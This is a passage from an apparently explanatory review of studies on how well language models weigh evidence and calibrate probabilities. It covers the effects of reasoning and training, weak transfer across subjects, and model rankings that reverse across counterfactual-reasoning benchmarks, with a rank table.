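Filbry and colleagues' comparison also helps separate the effects of reasoning and release date. In a game of 20 Questions, models had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. Without reasoning, even the 2026 models gave the right animal a final probability at least 30 points below an ideal reasoner's. Turning on reasoning in the same models substantially reduced the gap. In the protein test, newer models without reasoning often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the older ones did no better than guessing. Newer training therefore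 seems to have helped these models find the best hypothesis more than it helped them judge how probable it was.

Training can also improve the size of the updates without written reasoning. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with a score that rewarded accurate probabilities, and its slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89. A version that reasoned first did slightly worse overall than one that answered directly. This is consistent with the coin and protein results, because those tasks require counting or calculation, while judging whether one biology experiment is relevant to another mostly doesn't.

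The benefits of training may not carry over to other subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its overall level of confidence stayed right, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on number tests that the 32B model had chosen with advice. Its success rate rose from 21% to 59%, above the untrained 32B model's 41%. In the machine game, it rose only from 32% to 38%, which wasn't significant.

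### Rankings that reverse between tasks

A model can do better than another on one test of evidence and much worse on a second. DeepSeek trained Llama-3.3-70B on a stronger model's written reasoning to make a reasoning version. This version succeeded 35% of the time in the number game, compared with 21% for the original, but 41% of the time in the machine game, compared with 78% for the original. The two have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the reversal.

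Wang and colleagues also gave their six models two older tests. IfQA has short factual questions based on a supposition, and CounterBench has formal questions about specified causes. The table shows each model's rank.

| Model | WhatIfBench | IfQA | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 | 1 |
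| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Qwen3-Max ranked first on IfQA and last on CounterBench. The IfQA ranking could easily change, since all six scores were between 89.7% and 93.0%, but the CounterBench scores ranged more widely, from 76.7% to 85.7%. All three tests ask a model to accept a supposition, but they favour different models, even though they all fit a label as narrow as "counterfactual reasoning".

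Whether models outperform people also depends on the task. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, some models drew better inferences from evidence than people did, but all of them were worse at choosing which evidence to collect.

### Models from late 2026

Most published tests cover models that newer ones have replaced. Exceptions include Li and colleagues' coin test and Jhang's test with everyday situations. In the coin test, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Sol. In Jhang's test, gpt-6.1-sol's answers usually moved in the right direction.

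It's hard to tell whether size or reasoning explains these results, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, and users can't switch off Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning. The coin and everyday tests also don't sort hypotheses into plausible and implausible ones, so they don't show whether the newest models still need stronger evidence for a squirrel than for a fuse when instructed to judge by the evidence alone.
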